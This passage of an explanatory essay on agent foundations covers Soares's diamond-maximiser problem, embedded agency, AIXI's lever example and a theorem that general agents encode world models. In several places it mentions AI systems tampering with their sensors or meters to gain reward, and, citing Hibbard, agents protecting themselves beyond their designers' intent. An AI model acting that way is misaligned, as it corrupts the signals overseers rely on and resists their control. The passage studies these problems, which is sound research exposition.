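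But the amount of diamond in the universe isn't a sensor reading. Two programs might predict the same camera images even though one represents a vault full of diamonds and the other a vault full of glass. To rank the plans, the machine would have to look inside each program and find whatever represents carbon atoms and their bonds. The search selects programs only by their outputs, so nothing makes them represent atoms in a form the machine could find and count.

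A programmer could avoid this by attaching a meter that measures diamond and telling the machine to maximise the reading. But the machine would then have a goal about its observations, which is the case Cifuentes excludes. It could tamper with the meter, just as the cleaning robot could cover its camera.

The machine's concept of diamond also has to keep working when scientific discoveries change its model of the world. It might start with a model made of atoms, then replace it with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it would have to identify covalent bonds again in the new model. People seem to manage this. Their early model of the world contains rocks and other people, and when they later learn that rocks consist of atoms, they still know what a rock is. In 2015 Soares didn't know how to write a program that could do the same.

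Researchers can now inspect trained networks to some extent. Richens and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers identify the state of a game board from a network's internal activity, then alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change to match. This is the kind of inspection that Soares wanted, but researchers often supply the list of board states themselves. Nobody could supply such a list for physics that the machine discovers before people do.

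### An agent inside its own world

Predicting a plan's results is also difficult because the diamond machine is part of the world it has to predict. Its circuits contain atoms too, and a factory robot might take them apart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls agents such as AIXI "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning that it is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts.

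AIXI's formula assumes that at every later step the agent will choose whichever action then looks best. This assumption fails if an action changes how the agent chooses. Suppose AIXI has ten steps left and has learned that pressing a green button gives a reward of 0.1 and pressing a red one gives nothing. Pulling a lever gives 0.5 once, but rewires the machine so that it presses red from then on. Without the lever, AIXI can get a total reward of 1. With the lever it will get only 0.5, but it pulls the lever because it assumes it will keep pressing green, and so calculates a total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.4.

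AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities to observations and rewards but not to its own actions. They can include the possibility that green stops giving rewards after someone pulls the lever, but not that AIXI will stop pressing green. For the same reason, AIXI can represent its destruction only as a long run of poor rewards, during which it goes on choosing actions.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the theory of embedded agents into four problems. The agent has to make decisions in a world that may contain copies of itself (*decision theory*) and represent a world larger than itself (*embedded world-models*). It also has to make sure any successor it builds keeps to the agent's goals (*robust delegation*) and stop its own parts from working against it (*subsystem alignment*). Solving these problems could make an agent harder to control. As Bill Hibbard noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*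 (2014), an agent that takes its own vulnerability into account will protect itself in ways its designers didn't intend.

The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version called *joint AIXI*, which looks for one set of rules that explains both its actions and its observations. Such an agent could at least consider that the lever might change what it does. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail, and the paper reports both positive and negative results. One difficulty is that the usual proofs that such an agent will learn assume that its hypotheses include the true process generating its history. For joint AIXI, that process includes the agent itself and is not among the hypotheses it considers.

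The same difficulty appears when AIXI meets another AIXI. Suppose the two play a game in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each would have to predict the other, but AIXI considers only environments that a computer can simulate or at least approximate in a certain way, and its opponent is not one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that analyses that require the true environment to be among AIXI's hypotheses don't apply here. We therefore can't use AIXI's optimality to work out how two equally capable agents should treat each other.

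### From a necessary part to a design

Information about the effects of actions is the only one of these parts that has been proved necessary for a general agent. The proof covers only agents with goals that take many steps, in a finite world where the states are already listed and no mistake is permanent, so it excludes an agent that can destroy itself. Nobody has proved that an agent must have senses or concepts like ours. The examples of the diamond machine and the lever suggest, but don't prove, that an agent with goals about the real world also needs a model it can inspect and some representation of itself.

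The world-model theorem also doesn't determine what form the information takes. In Marr's terms, it constrains what the system computes but not the algorithm. An enormous table that listed the right first move for every goal would give the investigator the same answers as a robot that imagined the ramp and planned ahead. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

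Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build agents with explicit models. Under their assumptions, the conclusion is correct if it means that every such agent ends up with the information a model contains. That doesn't mean a designer has to build a separate component for it. Training an agent on goals and rewards alone may spread the same information through the network's weights, without the designer deciding where to put it.

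The proof does limit what designers can expect, because no amount of training will produce an agent that reliably achieves long goals in a part of the world whose workings can't be learned. But the method for recovering the model only works on a finished agent. The investigator can get 0.7 from the robot only because it already handles goals with 100 tries.

Richens and colleagues suggest looking for small sets of "universal" tasks that an agent could master only by learning an accurate model. Developers could train an agent on these tasks, then check the result by asking it to choose between goals. They would still have to find a training method that works.
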